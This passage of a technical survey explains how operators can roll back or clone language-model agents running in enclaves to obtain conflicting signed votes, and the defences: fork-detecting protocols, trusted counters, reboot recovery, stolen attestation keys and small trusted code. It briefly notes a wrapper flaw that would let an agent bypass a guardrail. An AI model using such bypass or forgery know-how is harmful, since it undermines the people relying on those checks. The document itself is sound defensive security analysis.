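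Two copies of agent A can sign conflicting votes even when the signing key is kept inside the enclave. In the model that Brandenburger and colleagues use, the processor gives every copy of a program on the same machine the same secret key for encrypting its files. Both copies can therefore open the file that contains A's signing key and use it to sign their votes. Comparing public keys would not expose the cloning, because both signatures are valid under the one key that the group registered for A.

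The model will not detect the rollback either. Bottazzi and Park point out that a language model runs identically on an ordinary server and in an enclave, and that its only information about its surroundings comes from its context. If the restored transcript ends before slot 12, nothing in it indicates that A has already voted.

The same problem affects negotiations inside a single enclave. Bottazzi and Park study a design in which an inventor's agent and an investor's agent bargain in private. The program releases a binding contract if they agree and otherwise deletes the conversation. An operator who started this program twice might obtain two genuine contracts with different prices and give one to each party.

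*When Agents Handle Secrets* lists resistance to rollback among the properties that protected computing does not provide without additional mechanisms. Such mechanisms include a trusted counter and having recipients keep a record of the messages the enclave has sent them.

### Detecting a fork without a counter

Brandenburger and colleagues take the second approach in their protocol, Lightweight Collective Memory. Several clients share one enclave, and each keeps only two sequence numbers and a digest of the enclave's history.

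1. The client sends its request together with the sequence number and digest from its last reply.
2. The enclave compares them with its own entry for that client, and halts if they differ.
3. It carries out the request, assigns it the next number t, and updates the digest to h′ = hash(h, request, t, client).
4. It saves its encrypted state.
5. It replies with the result, t, h′ and the number of the latest request that a majority of clients are known to have seen.

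If the operator restores a file from before B's last request, B's next request will contain a newer number than the enclave has on record, and the enclave will halt. If he runs one copy for B and another for C, B's and C's digests diverge. He can then never connect C to B's copy again, because C's digest would not match. Public logs that offer fork consistency have the same property.

Clients can use the last number in the reply to prevent conflicting votes from both taking effect, rather than only detect them. Suppose six companies ask A for its vote, and each waits to act until a majority, at least four, have seen the reply. If the operator sends one vote to three companies and a conflicting vote to the other three, neither vote reaches four companies, so nobody acts. If he splits them four and two, only the vote sent to the four can take effect. The companies have to keep sending requests,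 because the enclave can confirm that a company received a reply only from that company's next message.

The protocol was designed for honest clients that share one secret key with the enclave, not for competitors. A dishonest C could use that key to forge A's replies to B, so the companies would need separate keys or signatures. A dishonest client could also help two conflicting votes each reach a majority by confirming both.

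This protection slows a database moderately. A protected database handled 72% to 98% as many requests as the same database in an enclave without the protection.

The enclave saves its state before it releases a reply, and in an extended version it saves the reply too. If the reply gets lost and the client asks again, the enclave resends the saved text instead of generating a new one. Some counter-based schemes recover from a crash by repeating the interrupted operation, which Brandenburger and colleagues note is only safe if the operation always gives the same result. A language model that repeats its vote may get a different one, so saving the reply is particularly useful for language models.

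### Counters and unexpected reboots

A trusted counter stops a rollback only if the counter itself is not rolled back. Hardware counters that survive a power cut are slow. *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) cites 80 to 250 milliseconds for one increment on Intel's SGX. That delay would hardly slow a language-model agent, but it is too long for FastBFT, the paper's replication protocol, which handles hundreds of requests per second. FastBFT therefore uses a fast virtual counter in the enclave's memory and uses the hardware counter only when the enclave saves its state.

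Simply writing the virtual counter to disk would not be safe. The operator could have A sign "commit" with number 12, restart the machine, and supply a file in which the counter still stands at 11. FastBFT prevents this by storing the value of the hardware counter in the same file. The procedure looks like this if the hardware counter starts at 5 and the virtual counter at 11:

1. Before a planned shutdown, the enclave raises the hardware counter to 6 and saves the pair (6, 11).
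2. When it starts again, it finds that the hardware counter matches the 6 in the file. It loads 11 and raises the hardware counter to 7.
3. It signs "commit" with number 12.
4. The operator cuts the power before the enclave can save anything, and restarts it with the old file.
5. The file says 6 and the hardware counter says 7, so the enclave refuses to sign.

Liu and colleagues do not spell out the increment in step 2, but something like it seems necessary. Without it, the hardware counter would still be at 6 after the power cut, and the old file would match.

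Under this rule, even an honest agent that loses power could never vote again. FastBFT treats such a reboot as a crash and lets the replica send a recovery request to its peers, which reply with signed statements of the current counter value and the messages since the last checkpoint. The enclave resumes once it has consistent values from f+1 different replicas, which is four in a group of seven that tolerates three faults.

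A leader could abuse this procedure by obtaining a signature for one request, forcing a reboot, asking its peers to reset its counter, and then signing a different request with the same number. The other replicas therefore refuse to help a leader that has rebooted unexpectedly. It can return only as an ordinary replica, after the group has chosen a new leader.

In the purchase protocol, every agent casts its own votes, so every agent poses this danger. The companies could readmit a restarted agent only for a new session, whose number they draw after the reboot. Any vote the operator obtained earlier would then carry the wrong number.

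### One counter for each identity

Counters that work perfectly can still allow a conflict if each running copy of A has its own. For example, copy 1 can sign "commit" with number 12 while copy 2 signs "abort" with number 12. A has then signed two messages for one number, although each counter has signed only one. The group must therefore register one counter for A and accept A's votes only with that counter's signature. The operator can then run any number of copies of the model, because the registered counter will sign only one message with number 12.

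A hardware counter makes it harder to move A to another machine, because the counter normally belongs to one computer. Brandenburger and colleagues observe that an administrator has to read the old counter's last value and set the new counter to match. If the old computer has broken down, nobody can read that value. Their protocol avoids the problem because the clients hold the evidence. The old enclave attests the new one, sends it the encryption key through a secure channel, stops working and hands over its state.

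A group that uses counters like the trinket in TrInc could retire an old counter by having it sign a final message. If the counter last signed number 12, its operator would have it sign this message with the highest number it can represent. This uses up all the remaining numbers, and the signed statement shows that the previous number was 12. The group could then register a new counter that starts at 13. If the old counter is lost before it signs the final message, it would be safer to start a new session, because the operator may be pretending to have lost it.

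### Stolen attestation keys

All of these defences depend on the hardware's signing key staying secret. Grigor and colleagues, citing work from 2024, warn that enclaves remain vulnerable to attacks that extract keys. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with current processors. The attack required physical access. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks.

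Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical and side-channel attacks from Omega's guarantees. This may be reasonable for a customer who uses a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears remote intruders. It is less reassuring when B and C want protection from A's operator and the machine is in his office.

An operator with a stolen attestation key does not need an enclave. He can create a signing key on an ordinary computer and forge a document stating that the attested program holds it. If the group registers that key for A, he can fill in the rest of the record as he pleases, including the hashes of the weights and transcript, the decoding policy and the message. If the counter is also an enclave whose attestation he can forge, he can sign both "commit" and "abort" with number 12. One dishonest operator could then split a group of seven companies that relies on attested counters to tolerate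 three faults.

The stolen key could come from a machine other than A's. Brandenburger and colleagues explain that the signature scheme SGX used at the time showed that a genuine SGX platform had signed, but deliberately hid which one. The companies can reduce this risk by registering specific machines and accepting only those.

After the theft, B can still check the vote by rerunning it, if it has the weights and the transcript, or by asking for a cryptographic proof of inference. B and C can also still compare the votes they received.

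Notarised transcripts move the risk to the notary's signing key. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with this key could undermine the proofs, and they suggest dividing the notary's role among several parties. Renting a machine from a cloud company also keeps A's operator away from the keys. Jin and colleagues take this approach and trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. A's operator could forge a document only if AWS were dishonest or compromised, but he could still rent two enclaves and run A in both.

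### The size of the trusted part

An operator who finds a mistake in the attested code may not need to steal a key. Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in their wrapper program could let the developer's agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. They propose loading only prompts, which cannot run as code.

Designs differ widely in how much code has to be correct. Liu and colleagues needed 191 lines for the trusted counter of MinBFT, the 2f+1 protocol mentioned earlier, and 1,042 lines for FastBFT's trusted part, which also generates and distributes secrets. They consider both small enough to verify. Putting an entire crash-tolerant protocol into the enclave would take more than 4,000 lines.

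A full model stack is far larger than a trusted counter such as MinBFT's. Omega's platform includes a security monitor, a Linux system and a Python orchestrator, and it depends on the GPU's protection. The software that runs the model adds to this. The enclave in Jin and colleagues' system also contains a Linux kernel, although the model runs outside it. Giantsidi and colleagues estimate that a protected virtual machine has 2.3 million lines of code, about 12,000 times as many as MinBFT's counter.

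Keeping the counter and its key in the same enclave as the model is therefore risky, because a bug in a tool or in the serving software might expose both. If the counter sits in a separate device with its own key, an operator who breaks into the model's enclave can make A vote however he wants, but he still gets only one signed vote for slot 12. The separation also helps if he steals the processor's attestation key, provided the group registered the device's key directly instead of relying on the processor to attest to it.
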